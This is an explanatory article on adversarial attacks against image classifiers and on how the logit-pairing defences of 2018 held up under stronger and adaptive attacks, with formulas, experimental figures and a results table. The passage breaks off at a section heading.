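# Adaptive attacks on defences that align the logits or features of clean and adversarial images

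## Adversarial examples, white-box attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Adversarial examples matter for security, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two other reasons to study them. Searching for the worst possible input can expose rare failures that random testing would almost never find, and classifiers that match people on ordinary photographs do far worse than people on attacked ones.

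Since 2018, researchers have tried to remove this weakness by training networks to produce nearly the same internal activations for a clean image and its altered copy. The best-known early defence of this kind is adversarial logit pairing, developed by researchers at Google Brain. Some of these defences lost almost all of their reported accuracy when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them, while others kept part of it. Explaining the difference requires being precise about what a classifier computes and how much can be concluded from a failed attack.

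### What a classifier computes

A deep image classifier consists of a feature extractor followed by one linear layer. The feature extractor is a stack of layers that turns an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the activations of the last hidden layer. These activations are the *features*, or the *representation*, of the image, and the same words apply to the activations of any earlier hidden layer. The linear layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant for each class:

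$$z(x) = W\,h(x) + b.$$

The entries of $z(x)$ are the *logits*, one score per class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to lower the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose correct class is $y$, that loss is

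$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The *margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, $z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$. The model classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive.

Loss and margin can come apart in a way that matters for everything that follows. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first being correct. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.67. Multiply all three logits by ten and the ranking stays as it was, so the classifier makes the same decision, but the probability rises above 0.9999 and the loss drops almost to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show what this does to the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

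$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

As $p_y$ approaches one, every coefficient in this expression approaches zero, and in finite precision the computed gradient may be exactly zero. Most attacks use that gradient to decide how to change the image, so a network can become harder to attack merely because its logits have grown, even if its decision on every possible image stays the same.

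### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A claim of robustness needs a *threat model*, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, it is unclear which experiment would refute the claim.

For images the usual limit on capability is an $L_\infty$ budget, $\epsilon$. The attacker may submit any image $x'$ for which

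$$\max_k |x'_k - x_k| \le \epsilon,$$

where $k$ runs over all the colour values of all the pixels. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range, and 16/255 allows about 6%. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can use all of it everywhere at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values to adjust. Papers write the same budget in different ways: 8/255, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or simply 8.

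Budgets are hard to compare across datasets. On MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, researchers commonly allow changes of 0.3 of the pixel range, or 76.5 of 255 levels, because the digits remain legible. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) claimed robustness on ImageNet at up to 16/255, four times the leaderboard's figure. Budgets also have an absolute ceiling, because an attacker who can change each value by more than half the range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

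The budget rests on the assumption that small changes do not alter an image's true class. This is nearly right at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with people on attacked images and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer fit their original label. A perfect score at that budget is therefore not a sensible target. Real attackers also need not stay within the budget. Carlini and colleagues defend robustness within it as a necessary condition, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

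Most of the defences discussed here are claimed to be robust to *white-box* attacks, where the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence itself. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must work from queries or from a substitute model. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography since the nineteenth century, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

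### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with white-box access can treat the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem: find the allowed image with the highest loss. The cheapest attempt, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

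$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed images, and the projection $\Pi_S$ clips any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Reported robustness can depend heavily on the attack's settings. If the step size is too small, the attack progresses slowly and may get stuck at a minor local maximum of the loss. If it is too large, the attack skips over narrow regions where the classifier fails. More steps give the search more time to converge. Random restarts repeat the search from different random points within the budget, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing,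 has typical defaults for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 100 steps.

Adding steps and restarts to an attack lowers accuracy only modestly when the defence does not interfere with gradient-based attacks. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger drop for an MNIST model trained with a penalty on the size of its logits. The model looked moderately robust under the default attack settings, with 70.6% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 5.0% when the attack used larger steps, more of them, and 10,000 restarts.

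The update above is *untargeted*, meaning that it succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and lowers the loss $L(\theta, x', t)$ instead, to make the classifier predict $t$. This is harder, so a successful targeted attack is a stronger result for an attacker. For a defender, resisting only targeted attacks is a weaker result than resisting untargeted ones, because a model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one, while a model that withstands targeted attacks may still make some other mistake.

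Targeted attacks are still a reasonable choice on ImageNet because many of its thousand classes are closely related. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend them, arguing that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means little. Their advice concerned how to judge attacks, and Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, point out that it does not carry over to showing that a defence is secure. Targeted tests also produce two different numbers, the share of images that end up in the chosen class and the share that the classifier still gets right. An image pushed into a third class counts towards neither.

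### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record uses the attack as a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the worst allowed version of each image, and the outer part searches for weights that do well even on those versions. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Each update changes the network slightly, so PGD has to run again for every batch, which requires much more computation than ordinary training. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

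If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value of the whole expression would guarantee that no allowed image could produce a high loss. PGD only approximates this maximum, but Mądry and colleagues gave experimental evidence that the approximation is good. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture concerns the networks they examined, and changing the training loss can alter the loss surface that the attack has to climb.

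Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 with their ordinary counterparts and found that, where the architectures roughly matched, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. The most robust model on the list scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020 that serves as a standard minimum test.

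### What an attack can prove

Robust accuracy under a given attack is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right. Researchers mainly want to know the accuracy under the best attack that the budget allows, but they normally can't compute it because there are far too many allowed images to search. Random sampling is not a substitute because it can easily miss rare failures that an adversary would deliberately search for. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, testing a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

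Every attack therefore errs in the same direction. When it finds an adversarial example, the example exists; when it finds none, one may exist anyway. A *certificate* works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the answer for a particular image, and images without a proof may be safe too. For any classifier and test set, then,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}.$$

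Certificates would settle most disputes about defences if they were tight, but they rarely are for large networks. Mosbach and colleagues note that useful lower limits on robust accuracy usually require a special training procedure, which may interfere with the defence being tested, and that in 2018 the methods did not scale to ImageNet. The evidence on pairing defences therefore consists almost entirely of upper limits, and the true robust accuracy may be lower than the reported figure.

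*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. The paper showed that an ImageNet defence that cleaned images with a denoising network, which had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation at a budget of 2/255, had 0% under stronger attacks. Obscurity is a particular hazard for any defence trained against an attack, because training can lower the measured loss either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for that attack to find.

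### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Its causes include the overgrown logits described earlier, operations with no usable derivative, random choices at test time, and very long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues used the narrower term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. They examined nine defences that had been accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

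The same paper lists five symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. A method that takes many steps should never lose to one that takes a single step, unless it gets stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. One of the nine defences had a claimed accuracy of 80% against a white-box attack, yet images made to fool a different network brought it down to 67%.
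- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack that could change every value by 255/255 left one classifier with 16% accuracy, where the correct figure is zero.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

Evaluators still use these signs. *Auto-ART* automatically compares white-box with black-box results before the main test begins. In a clear example from *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence that compresses and reconstructs images before classification held up well against attacks using gradients taken through the compression step but failed under black-box attacks. Agreement between dissimilar attacks, by contrast, is mildly reassuring. The adversarially trained models in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training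 Loss Cannot See* (2026) lost no further accuracy when the evaluators added AutoAttack's other two components, one of which uses no gradients, to its two variants of PGD.

A defence can pass all five checks and still not be robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that the symptoms might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the field had begun to mistake the list for a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, but the point applies more generally, since a defence can obfuscate gradients without showing any of the listed symptoms.

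Beyond the checklist, an evaluation needs an *adaptive attack*, designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. This often means changing the function that the attack maximises. *MeanSparse* (2024) presents a defence that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, and tests it with a version of PGD that also penalises any change in the features the defence would suppress. The modified attack was stronger than plain PGD, but the defence kept a small advantage. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the worst attack was 55.26% with the defence at the strongest setting reported and 51.56% without it.

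Designers who attack their own defences may not try hard enough, or may reuse an attack that suited an earlier defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their own designers. Using familiar tools, they reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the original claim. An adaptive attack thus gives a tighter upper limit on a defence's accuracy under attack than a stock attack does, but how tight depends on the skill and persistence of whoever built it.

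### The general form of a pairing defence

Ordinary adversarial training requires a perturbed image to receive the right label, and nothing more. Kannan and colleagues observed that it gives the network no information that the perturbed copy of a picture resembles the original more closely than it resembles any other picture of the same class. A pairing defence supplies that information through an extra term in the training loss:

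$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(g_\theta(x),\, g_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is usually a perturbed copy of $x$ from an inner attack, and $g_\theta$ gives either the logits or the features of a hidden layer. $D$ is a distance, such as the squared difference summed over all entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this distance relative to the classification loss. Designs differ in these choices and in whether the classification loss covers clean images, perturbed images or both. Defences that pack each class tightly in feature space follow the same pattern, but replace $g_\theta(x')$ with a central point for the class.

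The idea of keeping clean and adversarial logits close is slightly older than its best-known version. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including cascade adversarial training, which had a loss term for this purpose. It was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and they could not reduce the accuracy it claimed. However, it claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where plain adversarial training had over 70%.

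If such a term kept an image's logits or features close enough to their clean values under every allowed change, this would certify that the predicted class cannot change. Suppose that no allowed change moves the logit vector by more than a Euclidean distance $d$. The difference between any two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, so an image whose margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,d$ cannot change class. Similarly, if no allowed change moves the last hidden layer by more than $r$, the gap between the logits of classes $y$ and $j$ changes by at most $\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert\, r$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the corresponding rows of $W$.

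The conditions are hard to meet. The bound has to hold for every allowed image, but training measures the distance only at the one perturbed copy that the inner attack produced. The bound also has to be small relative to the margin, and a penalty that shrinks all the logits together reduces both the distance and the margin. Finally, it has to hold for test images, which the network never saw in training. Only attacks that search for the images the inner attack missed can therefore test whether a small distance in training means robustness at test time.

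## Logit pairing on ImageNet and its re-evaluation, 2018

By early 2018 adversarial training had made networks partly robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it was unclear whether it would work on ImageNet, where larger images make each step of PGD require far more computation. In a March 2018 preprint on adversarial logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues reported that plain adversarial training barely worked at this scale and that adding a pairing penalty improved it greatly. Later that year, two other groups attacked networks trained with the penalty. One found essentially no robustness in the network it tested, while the other found a small benefit in some settings and none, or a loss, in others.

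### Three penalties on the logits

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) builds on a version of adversarial training in which half of every batch is clean and half is perturbed. For $m$ clean images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, PGD produces $m$ perturbed copies $x'_i$, and training lowers

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(z(x_i),\,z(x'_i)\big).$$

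The first sum is the classification loss on both halves of the batch. The second is the pairing loss, which compares each image's logits with those of its perturbed copy.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) needs no inner attack. It takes clean training images two at a time, at random and regardless of class, and penalises the difference between their logits:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}D\big(z(x_i),\,z(x_{i+m/2})\big).$$

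Logit squeezing (LSQ) does away with the pairs as well and penalises the length of each logit vector:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert z(x_i)\rVert.$$

For both methods, Kannan and colleagues first added Gaussian noise to the training images. Neither penalty uses adversarial images, and a network can lower either one just by keeping its logits small.

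Unlike adversarial training, ALP links each image to its perturbed copy. Kannan and colleagues hypothesised that this link would lead the network to base its logits on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and to ignore the perturbation. They also compared ALP to distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. In this comparison, the clean and perturbed versions of an image each serve as a reference for the other.

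Virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from unlabelled images, has a similar penalty. It compares the output probabilities for the two versions of an image using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. TRADES, a defence from 2019, also compares probabilities. If the two versions have the same logits, adding a constant to every logit of one version increases the distance between the logit vectors but leaves the divergence at zero, because the probabilities don't change. Kannan and colleagues found that pairing logits worked better on MNIST across several settings. They suggested that this might be because logit pairing also penalises such shifts, or because the divergence's gradients tend to vanish.

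CLP and LSQ attracted interest mainly because they added little computation. They needed no inner attack, and comparing a few logits hardly lengthened training. Their reported accuracy was also not far below that of adversarial training. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% under PGD, against 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLP reached 39.1% against 44.4%, under a ten-step attack with a budget of 12/255. Kannan and colleagues hoped that such methods would lead to defences that were "essentially free". They also found that Gaussian noise during training, with no penalty, raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from nearly zero to about 25%. They took this as a sign that other simple changes to training might help, but it could have prompted more caution, because an attack that such a small change can weaken may be a poor attack on the resulting network.

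### The ImageNet results

The main result came from Inception v3, a convolutional network used in many earlier ImageNet papers. Under a white-box targeted attack with a budget of 16/255, the network trained with ALP classified 27.9% of the test images correctly and ranked the correct class among its top five for 55.4%. Mixed adversarial training without the pairing loss classified 3.9% correctly, and the best earlier defence 1.5%. The ALP network's accuracy on clean images was 72%, which Kannan and colleagues considered a slight and acceptable drop.

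A second architecture, ResNet-101, did slightly better against the white-box attack, with 30.2% accuracy. Two simpler ways of regularising the same architecture gave almost no protection. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, reached 1.6%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes.

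ALP also appeared to match the best defence against black-box attacks, ensemble adversarial training, but partly because ALP's own adversarial images lowered that defence's score. Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on adversarial images made for other networks, and all ten top teams in a 2017 competition had used it. Adversarial images made for an ALP network lowered its accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%, the same figure that Kannan and colleagues gave for ALP. Mixed adversarial training without pairing had an accuracy of 36.5%.

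All the white-box results on ImageNet came from PGD with at most ten steps. Kannan and colleagues considered PGD the strongest attack then available, but acknowledged that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to what they had measured, and that someone might develop attacks against their work.

### A longer attack on the released model

Code and pretrained models for ALP became public in July 2018, and Engstrom and colleagues published their evaluation of one of those models the same month. They began with the released evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 steps alone lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until the loss stopped changing.

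At a budget of 16/255, with a randomly chosen target class for each image, the attack produced the target class for 98.6% of images. The network classified 0.6% correctly and assigned the remaining 0.8% or so to some other class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also had about 0% accuracy at this budget, so the pairing penalty had made the released model almost no more robust to a persistent attacker.

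This attack maximised the usual loss by following its gradient, with nothing designed for ALP, and differed from the original test mainly in running for more steps. If a network looks robust after ten or twenty steps but has less than 1% accuracy after a thousand, the short attack stopped long before it had found the adversarial examples that the gradient could lead to.

To see why the attack needed so many steps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images. Each plot starts from an image $\hat x$ and shows

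$$\ell(a,b)=L\big(\theta,\;\hat x+a\,r_1+b\,r_2,\;y\big),$$

where $r_1$ is the sign of the loss gradient at $\hat x$ and $r_2$ is a random vector whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. Moving along $r_1$ shows what a gradient-based attacker would encounter at first, and moving along $r_2$ shows an arbitrary direction for comparison. Around some images, the loss of the ALP network was unusually low close to the original and rose and fell irregularly farther out. The ordinary network had a smoother surface that was easier to climb.

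A second set of plots showed the loss during individual attacks and marked the step at which each one succeeded. Both targeted and untargeted attacks took more steps to succeed on the ALP network, and Engstrom and colleagues reported that this was generally true of all the images they examined. Such a bumpy loss surface slows PGD because the sign of the gradient at one point is a poor guide to which direction will help the attack a few steps later, but adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget.

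The plots are suggestive at best, since each shows a two-dimensional slice through a space with thousands of dimensions, and the irregularity appeared around only some images. The attack results do not depend on the plots.

### Two objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ALP departed from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues in two ways that could weaken it.

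One difference is that the min-max problem applies the classification loss only to images produced by the inner attack, whereas ALP, as Engstrom and colleagues wrote it, applies that loss only to clean images. The perturbed copies enter ALP only through the pairing loss, so nothing directly penalises a wrong answer on a perturbed image. If the inner attack fails to move the logits very far, the pairing loss is small, even if a better attack could have moved them further.

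This objection applies more to the released model than to the method the paper recommended. Mosbach and colleagues pointed out that Kannan and colleagues had mainly advocated combining the pairing loss with half-and-half adversarial training, in which half of the classification loss is computed on perturbed images. The network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked was trained with a classification loss on clean images only.

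The other objection was that the inner attack was targeted. The image that the network most confidently assigns to a chosen wrong class is generally not the one with the highest loss for the correct class, because some other wrong class may be easier to reach. Training on targeted examples therefore underestimates the worst-case loss that the min-max problem is meant to minimise. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because Athalye and colleagues had recommended them for ImageNet, but that recommendation did not extend to training.

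Later experiments support the second objection only in part. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes, using both kinds of inner attack. The targeted attack always aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. When half the training images were clean and half adversarial, changing from targeted to untargeted inner attacks raised accuracy under their strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 17.9%. With the pairing loss added, the same change raised it from 13.5% to 20.1%. They concluded that the hypothesis was right. But when all the training images were perturbed, the change lowered accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 12.5%, and accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 19.6%. An untargeted inner attack at this budget may have been too hard for that network to learn from.

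At the end of 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues also used targeted inner attacks in an ImageNet defence, described in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained only on perturbed images, with randomly selected target classes, and their networks kept much of their accuracy under targeted attacks of 2,000 steps. The use of a targeted inner attack alone therefore does not explain why the released ALP model collapsed, at least against targeted attacks. A better candidate explanation is that its classification loss included no perturbed images.

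### Step sizes and restarts

Mosbach and colleagues presented a broader re-evaluation at a NIPS workshop in December 2018, covering all three penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had released no CLP or LSQ models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, using the original paper's small convolutional network for MNIST. They also trained ALP models in several combinations with adversarial training and tested one ALP model from the official release.

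They still used PGD but searched for good settings instead of accepting the defaults. For each model, they recorded the accuracy at each combination in a grid of step sizes and step counts. They then ran the attack with a strong combination from many random starting points. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used random targets on Tiny ImageNet. Each evaluation used 1,000 test images.

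On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5 of 255 levels, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels each. The fall in LSQ's accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0% came in two stages. Raising the step size to 50 levels and the number of steps to 200 lowered it to 39.0%, still with a single run, and ten thousand restarts did the rest. CLP fell from 62.4% to 29.1% and then to 4.1%. (The 70.6% for LSQ is lower than the 86.4% in the original paper, so this was not an exact reproduction of its model.)

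The default attack's step of 2.55 levels is about 3% of the budget, so the attack can get stuck at the first small peak it reaches. A step of 50 levels, about two-thirds of the budget, can move past that peak. Restarts matter most when few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If only one in a thousand does, a single run will almost always fail, a hundred runs have about a 10% chance of finding one, and ten thousand will nearly always succeed.

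Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images and compared it with $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. A loss above that value means the correct class has a probability below 0.1. Since the ten probabilities add up to one, another class must then have more than 0.1, so the classifier is wrong. For some images nearly every run passed this threshold, while for others only a few did. Running PGD once, as was usual, would have counted those last images as safe.

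The same procedure had far less effect on adversarially trained networks. With half-and-half adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy fell from 95.6% under the default attack to 93.1% with more and larger steps, and to 88.2% with 10,000 restarts. This drop of about seven points is much smaller than the 65 points that LSQ lost, but it suggests that even the standard figures for robust MNIST networks were somewhat too high.

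On CIFAR-10, the default attack would have led to the wrong choice of defence. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, LSQ had 27.0% accuracy, more than any of the adversarially trained networks, with or without pairing. With 400 larger steps and 100 restarts, its accuracy fell to 1.7%, below all of them. CLP fell from 2.8% to 0.0%. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) later defended the squeezing penalty and included a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy levelled off after nine restarts, but that result does not change the earlier models' low accuracy under the longer attack.

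Mosbach and colleagues also plotted loss surfaces, but in two random directions, without using the gradient. The CLP network on MNIST had many local maxima, which is consistent with attacks on it needing restarts. The plots for ALP are harder to interpret. On MNIST, a network trained with ALP and a clean classification loss had a local maximum right at the original image, which could easily trap an attack, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy against the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding surface looked suitable for gradient-based attacks. A distorted surface is therefore a reason to test a network with stronger attacks, but does not by itself show that the network lacks robustness.

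### A cheaper attack without gradients

An attack with 200 steps and 10,000 restarts can require two million gradient computations for one image. Mosbach and Andriushchenko acknowledged this problem on the page for their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, where they released the trained models and invited other researchers to break them with less computation.

*Square Attack* (2019) tested logit pairing models with an attack that computes no gradients. At each step, the attack shifts the pixels in a randomly placed square of the image, by the same amount within each colour channel, and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The attacker needs the network's output scores but not its weights. On MNIST, one run with at most 20,000 queries lowered accuracy to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for LSQ, compared with 4.1% and 5.0% for PGD with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10,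 it lowered accuracy to 0.2% for CLP and 7.2% for LSQ, but PGD with many restarts was stronger.

A single run of white-box PGD had left the two MNIST models with 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy. A black-box attack lowered accuracy much further, an unusually clear example of one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed.

Attacks that avoid exact gradients did not all work well. Mosbach and colleagues had also tried SPSA, which estimates the direction of the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly displaced points. One run of SPSA on MNIST left CLP with 44.8% accuracy and LSQ with 54.1%. It did better than default PGD but much worse than Square Attack, probably because it still follows the local gradient and can get stuck at the same local maxima of the loss. Square Attack can jump between distant images within the perturbation budget. SignHunter, another black-box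 method that *Square Attack* includes for comparison, did hardly better than a single run of PGD, leaving 62.1% and 65.7%. An evaluator who had used SignHunter as an independent check on PGD, a white-box attack, would have seen similar results and wrongly concluded that the PGD figures were reliable.

### What pairing added to adversarial training

ALP's accuracy did not collapse like that of the two penalties that take little compute, at least on the smaller datasets. The table gives accuracy in the experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, first under the default attack and then under the strongest one. "Half" means that half of the images in the classification loss were perturbed, and "full" means that all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacks used in training targeted the least likely class.

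| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| CLP | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| LSQ | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, clean classification loss | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
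| Half adversarial training with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Full adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

With half adversarial training, the pairing loss raised final accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. With full adversarial training, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and raised it by only 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, where the network also lost 4.2 points on clean images. Pairing may make up for the clean half of the batch by giving perturbed images more influence on training, and so may add little when every image in the classification loss is already perturbed. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

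Several of the differences are too small to support firm conclusions. With 1,000 test images, each MNIST figure near 88% has a standard error of about one percentage point from random sampling, and most settings had only one network. According to the paper's text, ALP with a clean classification loss gained 1.7 points over adversarial training on MNIST. In the paper's table, however, that network led half adversarial training by 0.7 points and full adversarial training by 0.9, and the 1.7-point gain is for ALP combined with half adversarial training.

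The result on CIFAR-10 is more substantial. ALP with a clean classification loss kept 10.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.3% for half adversarial training and 6.7% for full. Its clean accuracy was also higher than that of full adversarial training, at 71.5% compared with 65.7%. Restarts lowered its accuracy under attack only slightly, from 11.7% after a single 400-step run, so the remaining accuracy is less likely to reflect a search that stopped too early. All the figures are low because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the networks were small. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gain was real robustness or only a more distorted loss surface.

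The same method had the opposite result on Tiny ImageNet. The accuracy of ALP with a clean classification loss fell from 17.2% under the default attack to 0.8% under the strongest. A network with the same description in the paper's appendix kept 0.3%. Kannan and colleagues had first trained the officially released model on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on Tiny ImageNet. It had the best accuracy in the comparison under the default attack, at 31.8%, and by far the best clean accuracy, at 72.0%. Its accuracy fell to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts. Full adversarial training without pairing had lower clean accuracy (41.2%) and lower accuracy under the default attack (25.5%), but kept 16.3% under the strongest attack.

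Pairing could also reduce clean accuracy. With untargeted inner attacks and half adversarial training, it raised final accuracy against random-target attacks on Tiny ImageNet from 17.9% to 20.1%, the highest in the study, but lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the defence's user expects to be attacked.

### How far the two re-evaluations disagree

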